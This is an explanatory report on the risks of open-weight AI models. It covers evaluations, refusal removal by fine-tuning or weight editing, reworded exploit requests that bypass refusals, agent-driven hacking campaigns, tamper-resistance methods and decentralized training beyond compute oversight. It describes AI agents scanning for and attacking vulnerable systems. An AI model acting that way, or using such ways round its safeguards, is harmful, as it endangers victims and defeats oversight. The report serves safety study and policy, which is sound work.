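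After the release of gpt-oss, other people repeated the part of the experiment that takes fewer resources, removing the model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of these modified versions have appeared. Training the model for harm takes more resources, and it would leave no public trace if someone did it in private.

### The gpt-oss result has aged

The conclusion about gpt-oss may still be right. When the study appeared at a conference in 2026, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had led them to believe the "net new harm" from releasing it was limited. But they were comparing it with what people could get in the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, well after o3. The change is even clearer in hacking. No model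 in OpenAI's study could get through a simulated network without hints, and less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different one.

Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued, and that the risk could grow gradually over a series of releases.

Newer biology tests of open models are less extensive. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, which makes the hacking comparison shaky.

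CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. The test measured only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so a detailed wrong answer scored as well as a correct one. The results therefore show how readily the models answer such questions, but not whether they can answer them correctly.

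The CAISI tests also show how much refusals depend on wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. When CAISI instead asked it to develop exploits, without mentioning a victim, it refused none of the ten tasks.

### Most open models get much less testing

OpenAI's study was unusual. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the testing of 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organization RAND. They argue that developers mostly test open models with methods designed for closed ones, and that these methods miss the extra risks of publishing weights. They propose a series of "proportional evaluation" approaches for open models. Only one of the 37 families satisfied the first four, and most satisfied none.

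Closed-model tests most clearly miss what happens when someone removes a model's refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on two older model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They removed the refusals either by fine-tuning a model on just 51 harmful requests with helpful answers, or by finding the pattern inside the model that goes with refusing and editing the weights so that it no longer appears.

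They then multiplied a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about relevant science, a proxy for dangerous knowledge, by the share of harmful requests it complied with. The result is zero if the model refuses every harmful request or gets every question wrong.

The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests when their refusals were intact, but compliance rose as high as 95% without them.

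| | 1 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals intact (5% compliance) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Refusals removed (95% compliance) | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Testing only the released versions would show almost no difference between the two models. Removing the refusals shows that the larger model knows more. The pattern matters more than the exact scores, since the science questions are harmless in themselves and a model could get a quarter of them right by guessing. Someone who can answer exam questions about microbes may still lack the practical skill to grow them.

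Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in leading developers' disclosures up to mid-2025 that Meta or Alibaba had tested models with the safeguards removed, and they found no safety evaluations at all from DeepSeek. Developers may do more than they disclose, but retraining a model to attack its safeguards takes a lot of computing power, and Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands of open models, with more released all the time.

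### Attackers do use these models, but mostly in ways others can see

Reports of attacks with "open-source AI" can describe different setups. An attacker might use DeepSeek through the company's website, where the company can see the requests, or download the weights and run them privately. Sometimes only the agent software, the program that lets a model carry out a long task by itself, is open source. The arguments about losing control of a released model apply fully only when the attacker runs the weights privately.

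The best-documented case of 2026 comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It found records of a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had connected DeepSeek to an open-source agent program called Hermes and sent it orders over the messaging app Telegram. The hacker used DeepSeek's official service rather than running a private copy of the model.

In one session in May 2026, the agent looked for computers running Langflow, a program with a known flaw. It downloaded a published attack and tried it on a vulnerable machine. When that failed, it switched to n8n, a more widely used program, and found more than 25,000 copies exposed in China. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and identified three that were vulnerable versions. None of the attacks worked, because the targets' settings blocked them.

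The same hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 says the automated attempts failed only narrowly and sees them as a sign that such attacks are now practical. That may be right, but Unit 42 has a reason to say so because it sells protection. The records show most clearly that the agent could pick its own targets quickly, but that the results still came from the hacker's manual work.

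A more serious attack hit Taiwan's government. In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that suspected Chinese hackers had broken in using AI agents that adapted as they went. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* calls the attack the first publicly known case of its kind. Dream recovered 1,395 files from the operation, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The files showed separate agents working on different targets. The attackers reached government suppliers and a government email system.

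SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* treats the breach as confirmed, but says that neither Taiwan nor Dream has formally confirmed who was behind it. The account of how far the agents acted alone rests on Dream's reading of the files. It is also unclear how much the attack depended on open weights. CyberScoop mentions open-source models, Axios open-source agents, and SecurityBrief Asia public models combined with open-source agent software. All three descriptions fit both attackers who ran the weights themselves and attackers who rented access from a host.

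Other reports give weaker evidence. CybersecAsia lists several hacking groups that used DeepSeek to write exploits or map companies' networks, but in one attack, on a Taiwanese company's email system, researchers only believed that the model was DeepSeek. Another group on the list used a closed product, Anthropic's Claude Code, by posing as security engineers. So there is good evidence that criminals and spies use models with public weights, but much weaker evidence that they needed the weights to be public.

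### Misuse on private machines is hard to observe

Before Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, the company had flagged and disabled an account it believes belonged to the Zhuhai hacker. When someone runs a model on a private machine, there is no account for a company to flag or disable. The victim sees only the attack, which may look the same whether a person, a closed model or an open model produced it.

Investigators often depend on mistakes. The hacker behind the Zhuhai operation had been fairly careful. Unit 42 found the operation only because the agent, when told to share some files, opened the hacker's entire home folder to the internet. The folder contained passwords for AI services, lists of targets and logs of what the agent had done.

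The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. Suppose attackers carried out 50 attacks through hosted services and 50 on private machines. If investigators identified the model in 20% of the hosted cases but only 2% of the private ones, the public record would contain ten hosted attacks and one private one. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but one would expect roughly this shortage of confirmed private cases whether private attacks are rare or common.

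Poor detection is much less of a problem for catastrophes. People would notice a mass poisoning or a week without electricity even if they never learned which model the attackers had used, and the police might find the model's weights on a suspect's computer. So poor detection can't explain why no such event has happened yet, but people have had only a few months to misuse the most capable open models.

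## Can safeguards survive once anyone can change the model?

When someone runs a model on a private machine, no one else is there to enforce safeguards against them. A filter shipped with the weights can still prevent accidents and deter people with little skill, according to Tse and colleagues, but a determined attacker will switch it off. A safeguard has to be in the weights themselves to restrain that attacker.

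Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights but leaves the dangerous knowledge in them. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them too burdensome. Researchers often measure tamper resistance by how many fine-tuning steps the safeguards withstand, where each step is a round of small corrections to the weights.

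| Method | What the developer does | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material before training | 10,000 steps, in small models |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge | Often only dozens of steps |
| Tamper-resistant training | Simulates attacks and trains the model to withstand them | Several hundred steps at most in outside tests |
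| Withheld modules | Confines a dangerous skill to one part of the model and keeps that part back | Small-scale demonstrations only |
| Encryption and hardware locks | Makes the weights usable only with a key or on approved chips | No demonstration on a leading model |

### Leaving the dangerous material out

If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal how. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The study, first released in August 2025, is the most detailed public test of the method.

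The filter targeted biology related to weapons. A program first searched each document for a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents passed. A small language model could then read the rest and clear the harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough. To measure what got through the filter, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on harmless topics close to dangerous ones.

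In the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the total. A shorter final phase used higher-quality text. In that phase, the "strong" filter again removed every flagged document (9%), while the "weak" filter used both stages and removed 5%. The small language model needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. The bigger drawback was that both filters removed a lot of harmless biology.

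Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that doesn't show the answer options, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had regained some of the knowledge but still had much less of it than the unfiltered model. They resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge. The filtered models did worse against one other attack, which manipulates a model's internal activity while it answers, but only when they were given the answer options.

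Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of ten thousand training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right text to train on may be the bigger obstacle. The harmless test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good an attacker's collection would need to be.

It is also unclear whether the result carries over to the leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study, and a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that get past the filter. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that the filtering didn't work. Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders can't easily tell why one succeeds and another fails.

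Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text, and the resulting models were no harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise information to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove them.

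### What a filtered model can still look up

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the right scientific abstract. When the researchers supplied the abstracts, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

The researchers then added a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Models with both safeguards mostly failed the questions even when given the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of safeguards failed.

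In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, thought this weakness was tolerable. He reasoned that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. By autumn 2026 he worried that the study had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering (O'Brien 2026). He wrote that AI agents speed up his experiments enormously even though he knows how to program. By the same reasoning, an attacker who has the right papers could still gain a lot from a model that can plan and carry out the work they describe.

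However, a model that is ignorant of biology might be bad at choosing and applying documents, just as human novices are worse than experts at finding answers online. Casper and colleagues find this plausible but know of no direct test in large models. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* don't resolve this, because each came with exactly the right abstract.

### Making a finished model forget

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability afterwards would have to retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning takes much less computation because the developer only trains the finished model a little further, suppressing its knowledge of a chosen subject while trying to preserve the rest. Circuit breaking is one such method.

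Unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues cite researchers who undid leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hidden subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that adapts such a model for a legitimate purpose could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

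Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about hazardous procedures. An attacker might then get a confident but useless answer. According to Casper and colleagues, models don't yet reliably stick to the false information when someone approaches the subject differently, and teaching it to them can disrupt their knowledge of other subjects.

### Training a model to resist tampering

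In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method called TAR. The developer simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Repeating this many times should produce a model that is hard to retrain for harm but still useful for everything else.

Simulating so many attacks takes a lot of computing. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison for that reason and because it was delicate. They cite two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They did test a similar method, circuit breaking with simulated attacks added, and it failed long before the filtered models did.

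TAR's record is fairly typical. Developers often report that their defences survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that has lasted more than several hundred steps against outside testers. Part of this gap comes from comparing examples with steps. If each step uses 16 examples, 300 steps use 4,800. But much of the gap is probably real, because developers train the model against a narrow set of attacks and outside testers can try others.

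### Holding part of the model back, or locking it

A developer might avoid the problem by withholding the dangerous part of the model. In the version Tse and colleagues describe, the developer arranges the original training so that a chosen ability ends up in a separate module, then publishes the model without that module. Unlike filtering, this lets the developer keep the complete model for trusted users. But as with filtering, an attacker could still teach the published model the missing ability. Researchers have shown the method working only at small scale.

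Another option is to split the model, with some of its layers on the user's device and the rest hidden on the developer's server. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and nobody has established how much of a large model a developer would need to hide.

Encryption and hardware locks keep the model whole but restrict who can run it. A hardware lock ties the weights to particular secure chips, which many smaller developers and users couldn't afford. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a developer could publish an encrypted model and still be the only one able to prepare requests for it. But current systems handle models with only tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has tens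 of thousands of times as many.

A split or locked model isn't strictly open-weight, since nobody can run all of it independently. Casper and colleagues see these methods as possible intermediate stages before a full release. They could give a developer time to find problems, but they would not protect the weights once they were fully released.

### Moonshot tries to take out the hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot applied data filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro. During further training, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

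Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
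|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The headline of AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) is true only compared with a version that Moonshot never released. The downloadable model solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Without the cuts, further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

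An attacker may easily recover even that sixth. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need only five attempts instead of three to beat the uncut version's score. Extra attempts would help less in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty, but they take an attacker very little effort.

The cuts look better by the standard Moonshot set itself, which was to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. K3.1 Pro scored almost five points below DeepSeek's model, and would have scored almost five points above it without the cuts. On this test, at least, the release therefore added little to what attackers could already download. That argument depends on Moonshot's own figures. It also shows how the baseline moves, since an 81% score looks modest next to that of DeepSeek's model.

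The most likely explanation for the small effect is that hacking overlaps heavily with programming. A model that can trace how a large program behaves and work out why it crashes has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw. The weapons-related facts in *Deep Ignorance* were easier to separate from the rest of biology. Removing more programming data would probably weaken hacking further, but it would also make the model worse at programming, the skill many customers want most.

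However, this was only a partial test of filtering, because K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot might have achieved more by filtering the data from the beginning, or by finding material that its filter missed. The published scores also don't show how well the cuts withstand fine-tuning. Attackers have an advantage here that they lack in biology, because software companies constantly publish flaws and a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works. Retraining a model this large would still take expensive hardware.

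### The open problems that matter most

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for managing the risks of open models, without ranking them. For catastrophic misuse, one of the most important is determining which kinds of harm data filtering can prevent. The evidence is encouraging for biology but poor for hacking. A closely related problem is whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material. If it can, even the most thorough filter will stop working once models reason well enough. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time.

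The lack of any lasting defence against information supplied at run time is at least as serious. Circuit breaking helps, but fine-tuning can remove it. Agents that search the web are now common, and an attacker can give one a library of papers without changing the model's weights.

Developers also need to know which kinds of tampering to test for before a release, since they can't withdraw the model if they test for the wrong ones. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether built-in resistance to tampering can be strong enough to be a meaningful barrier.

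Several of the other problems concern tracing models, for instance by hiding a durable mark in the weights or working out which model a derivative came from. Solving these might deter some attackers, but would mostly help investigators after the damage was done. A way to prove what data a model was trained on could do more, because outsiders could then check a developer's claim to have filtered out dangerous data. Current methods take far too much computing to use on a large model.

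Developers have reported little work on safeguards meant to survive changes to the model. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Companies have little incentive to pay for a safeguard that a persistent attacker can eventually remove.

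## Can a powerful model be trained with nobody in charge?

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data only works if somebody chooses the data, and testing a model before release only works if somebody decides when to release it. When strangers pool their computers to train a model, there might be nobody who does either. Several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections, but companies have led nearly all of these projects, and none has come close to the computing power used to train the leading models.

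### Why training needs constant communication

A large training run divides the work among thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the whole model and processes a different share of the text. After each batch, every machine calculates how it would change the model's weights. The machines then average their changes and apply the result, so all the copies are identical again before the next batch. Each set of changes contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model.

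Chips in a data centre can exchange this much data quickly because the links between them carry 400 billion bits per second or more, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home connections in the ordinary way:

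- A set of changes is 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each. Sending one set and receiving another moves about 43 trillion bits.
- At 60 million bits per second, that takes about eight days.
- DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, so it needed roughly 235,000 updates.
- At eight days each, 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years, without counting any time for the calculations themselves.

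### Exchanging less data

Most decentralized projects rely on a method from 2023 called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It lets the copies drift apart for a while before bringing them back together:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each machine trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of "inner steps", without contacting the others.
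3. Each machine compares its new weights with the ones it started from, which gives the total change it made.
4. In an "outer step", the machines exchange and average these total changes. They update the shared model and start the next round from it.

With 500 inner steps per round, the machines communicate once instead of 500 times, and the model is only slightly worse. In Epoch AI's example, this would cut 5,000 years to about ten.

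The machines can also compress what they send. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 makes the message eight times smaller, which would cut the ten years to about 15 months. Another option is to send only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), does both. For each block of 4,096 numbers, it picks the 64 largest and sends 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machine stores whatever it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes are eventually sent too.

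SparseLoCo made it possible to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet. The machines trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged their results in about 70 seconds (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Machines can wait even less by sending one part of the changes while they keep training, as in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025).

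### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo still requires each participant to hold the whole model, so few people could afford to contribute to Covenant-72B, although anyone was allowed to. A contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. A machine runs a piece of text through its layers and passes the intermediate result to the next machine, and the corrections later pass back through the machines in reverse order. The start-up Pluralis compresses these intermediate results about a hundredfold so gaming computers on home connections can take part. This method suits larger models better. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines must pass on but quadruples the calculations, so the machines spend a smaller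 share of their time communicating.

A more experimental approach gives each group of layers its own training goal, so that a machine can work on one group without constantly receiving data from the rest. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) found in simulations that this worked about as well as keeping every machine synchronized if 86% of the updates arrived on time, and much worse if fewer than about 60% did. The paper shows this only on small models.

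### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Developers often use reinforcement learning in the last stage of training a model. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computation, and machines can do it without communicating with each other. They can even use a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date.

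Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, a further-trained version of Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B. More than 800 machines took part, and those producing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralized training was the cause.

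A smaller experiment went better. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes using 14 Macs in four countries to produce attempts at biomedical questions. The model's success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. However, a single B200 chip did all of the training, so the chip's owner still controlled the run and could have stopped it or changed its goal at any time.

### The cost of adding machines

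Training becomes less efficient as it is split among more copies of a model that train separately. Epoch AI estimates that eight machines need 1.5 times as much computing in total as one machine to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase in machines multiplied the computing needed by 1.5 again, 64 machines would need 2.25 times as much as one, and 10,000 machines about six times as much.

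Nobody has tested DiLoCo with 10,000 machines, and the penalty might be smaller for large models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) predicted that above several billion weights, training two copies with DiLoCo would work slightly better than ordinary training, and confirmed this with models of 4 and 10 billion weights. But this result may not hold for thousands of copies.

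Machines also waste computing power while they wait for data. Pluralis trained an 8-billion-weight model on a mix of machines that kept joining and leaving, and it processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as it would have in a data centre.

### The largest runs so far

The amount of computing in a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. The estimates below use a common rule of thumb that puts this number at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

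| Run | Weights | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | – |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | – |

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is the strongest evidence that the method works at scale. It did slightly better on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6% and was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

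Consilience 40B had four times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU. Its developer, Nous Research, declared the run a success as a demonstration and turned to other models. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company called this a move from "provability to performance". Hermes 4.3, a later model, was the company's first finished product to receive all of its further training on the same network, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*.

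Orion-100B has the most weights of the five, but its training used only about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B's. The company Macrocosmos trained it for two days on 48 rented chips in five American data centres, then stopped to save money. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, with outside contributors to come later. Another company, 0G, advertises 107 billion weights, but for a training framework, not a model that people can download.

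### Most of these runs had a company in charge

In each of the main projects, a company wrote and published the training software. The table shows who controlled the rest of each project. None of the companies had to halt a run against the contributors' wishes, so the table's entries on stopping a run are inferences from who admitted participants and ran the essential servers.

| Run | Who could contribute | Who chose the data or tasks | Who could probably stop it | Who has the weights |
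|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Anyone |
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone with suitable chips | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Anyone |
| Consilience 40B | Approved participants | Nous Research | Nous Research | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone its entry server admitted | Pluralis | Pluralis | Split among the contributors |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200 chips | Covenant AI | Covenant AI | Anyone |

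Companies that publish weights under a free licence give up most of the practical benefits of owning them. (Who would own a model in law if no company had led the project is a separate question.)

Pluralis has gone furthest in dividing up the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as a model that contributors own collectively because none of them ever has all the weights. But Pluralis still had a central role in the training run. A single program called the Authorizer decided which machines could join and which layers they would work on, and the company's servers monitored the run and saved copies of the weights. Pluralis could presumably have assembled the whole model from those copies.

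Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines over the 40-day run, and describe Pluralis' own machines as a small set. But in a snapshot of the project's public dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, the company was supplying 92% of the computing power. Only 61 machines were connected, so the snapshot may date from before most contributors joined. Even so, it shows that machine counts can be misleading, since one data-centre chip can do the work of many home computers.

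Covenant-72B was more open. Participants registered through a blockchain called Bittensor, which paid them in its own currency, and at least 70 took part during the run. Up to 20 could contribute to each round. A program called a validator chose among them by testing whether each participant's update made the model better at predicting text. This helps catch people who submit junk or copy others' work, but it wouldn't necessarily catch someone who taught the model a hidden harmful behaviour. Covenant AI chose the data, adjusted the training settings partway through and did the final fine-tuning by itself.

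### What happened when the company left

In April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre" and accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of secretly being in charge. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Dare said that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant's projects, taken away the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels, retired its infrastructure, and pressured it by visibly selling its tokens.

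Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and that the sales were small. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves upgrades to the network.

The dispute shows that a run can have no central server and still depend on a few people who control the money or the rules. But after Covenant left, other participants restarted its three projects from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). This suggests that a project can continue without the company behind it.

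Steeves then promised to train a model with a trillion weights, and the restarted project planned to begin in May. In August it released Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion weights. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran for 70 days. Participants downloaded the current best model and trained it further, using whatever data and equipment they liked. If the new version was clearly better at predicting text, it replaced the current best, which happened 203 times. A planned successor has 110 billion weights, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting file of random numbers.

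Of these projects, Teutonic-I comes closest to having nobody in charge of what the model learned. The organizers fixed the model's structure and the test, but each participant chose their own training data. Nobody has published a list of that data or documented any safety training. Data filtering, the most promising safeguard against biological risks, would be very hard to apply to such a project, because every winning participant would have to filter honestly and the test rewards only better prediction.

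A project can be completely open without being decentralized. Marin, which began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and results during training. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the project's latest model has 535 billion weights and is being trained with computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen and Lori Huang. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned computation at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times what Covenant-72B used. Anyone can follow the training, but an identifiable group runs it on 11 large computer systems and could switch them off.

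### Could decentralized training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest ordinary ones. But the decentralized runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI says five and a half, which corresponds to a gap closer to 2,000-fold.

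The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If growth were tenfold a year, the gap would only halve each year and take about ten years to close, and if growth were fivefold, the gap would never close.

Decentralized training runs have fallen behind the trend so far in 2026. Twentyfold growth from Consilience 40B would have meant a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year. The largest decentralized run with published figures is still Covenant-72B, which used less than a tenth of that. Pluralis' 13-billion-weight model, trained in September, used only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP because it was a short test of new software. These projects recruit in public, so a much larger run would have been hard to miss, but one slow year doesn't prove that the trend is over.

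Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. It bases its lower estimate of what they could gather on Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers that simulates proteins. At its peak in 2020, the network performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to what it took to train GPT-4.

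That estimate is generous. Kryś and colleagues warn that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so the raw figure doesn't apply directly to training. If the sixfold penalty for 10,000 machines also applied, the run would achieve only what a data centre could with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The higher estimate is based on Bitcoin, whose users have built about $30 billion of equipment to earn its currency. Spending the same amount on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a leading model in 2025. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) had already used Bitcoin to argue that networks that pay their participants could outgrow any single company. Bitcoin used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But Long works at Pluralis and has an interest in that conclusion, and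 companies have since started building data centres that use a gigawatt or more each.

Bitcoin mining also pays people immediately in something they can sell, whereas a model earns nothing until it is good enough for customers to want it. Even then, it is hard to charge for a model if anyone can download its weights. That is one reason Pluralis wants to keep the weights divided among the contributors.

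Even a decentralized network the size of Bitcoin's would fall far short if the leading companies' training runs kept growing fivefold a year. After five years, those runs would be about 3,100 times larger than in 2025. To match them, a decentralized run would need about 3.1 million times as much computing as the largest decentralized run of 2025, but Epoch AI's most optimistic estimate allows for only about 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI also says that decentralized training could keep growing rapidly for three to six years, but at twentyfold a year, it would reach the 5,000-fold limit in less than three. Better chips would raise these limits, though probably not by a factor of 600.

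If the leading companies stopped scaling up, decentralized projects growing twentyfold a year would close a thousandfold gap in less than two and a half years, and a Bitcoin-sized network would be big enough. Decentralized projects also benefit as everyone finds ways to train better models with less computing. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, they could therefore produce dangerous models without ever catching up.

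### What this means for oversight

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that training a leading model takes a huge data centre. Governments can find such a site by its power use, keep track of who buys the chips, and ask cloud companies who rents them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, accuracy falls when several providers share the work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

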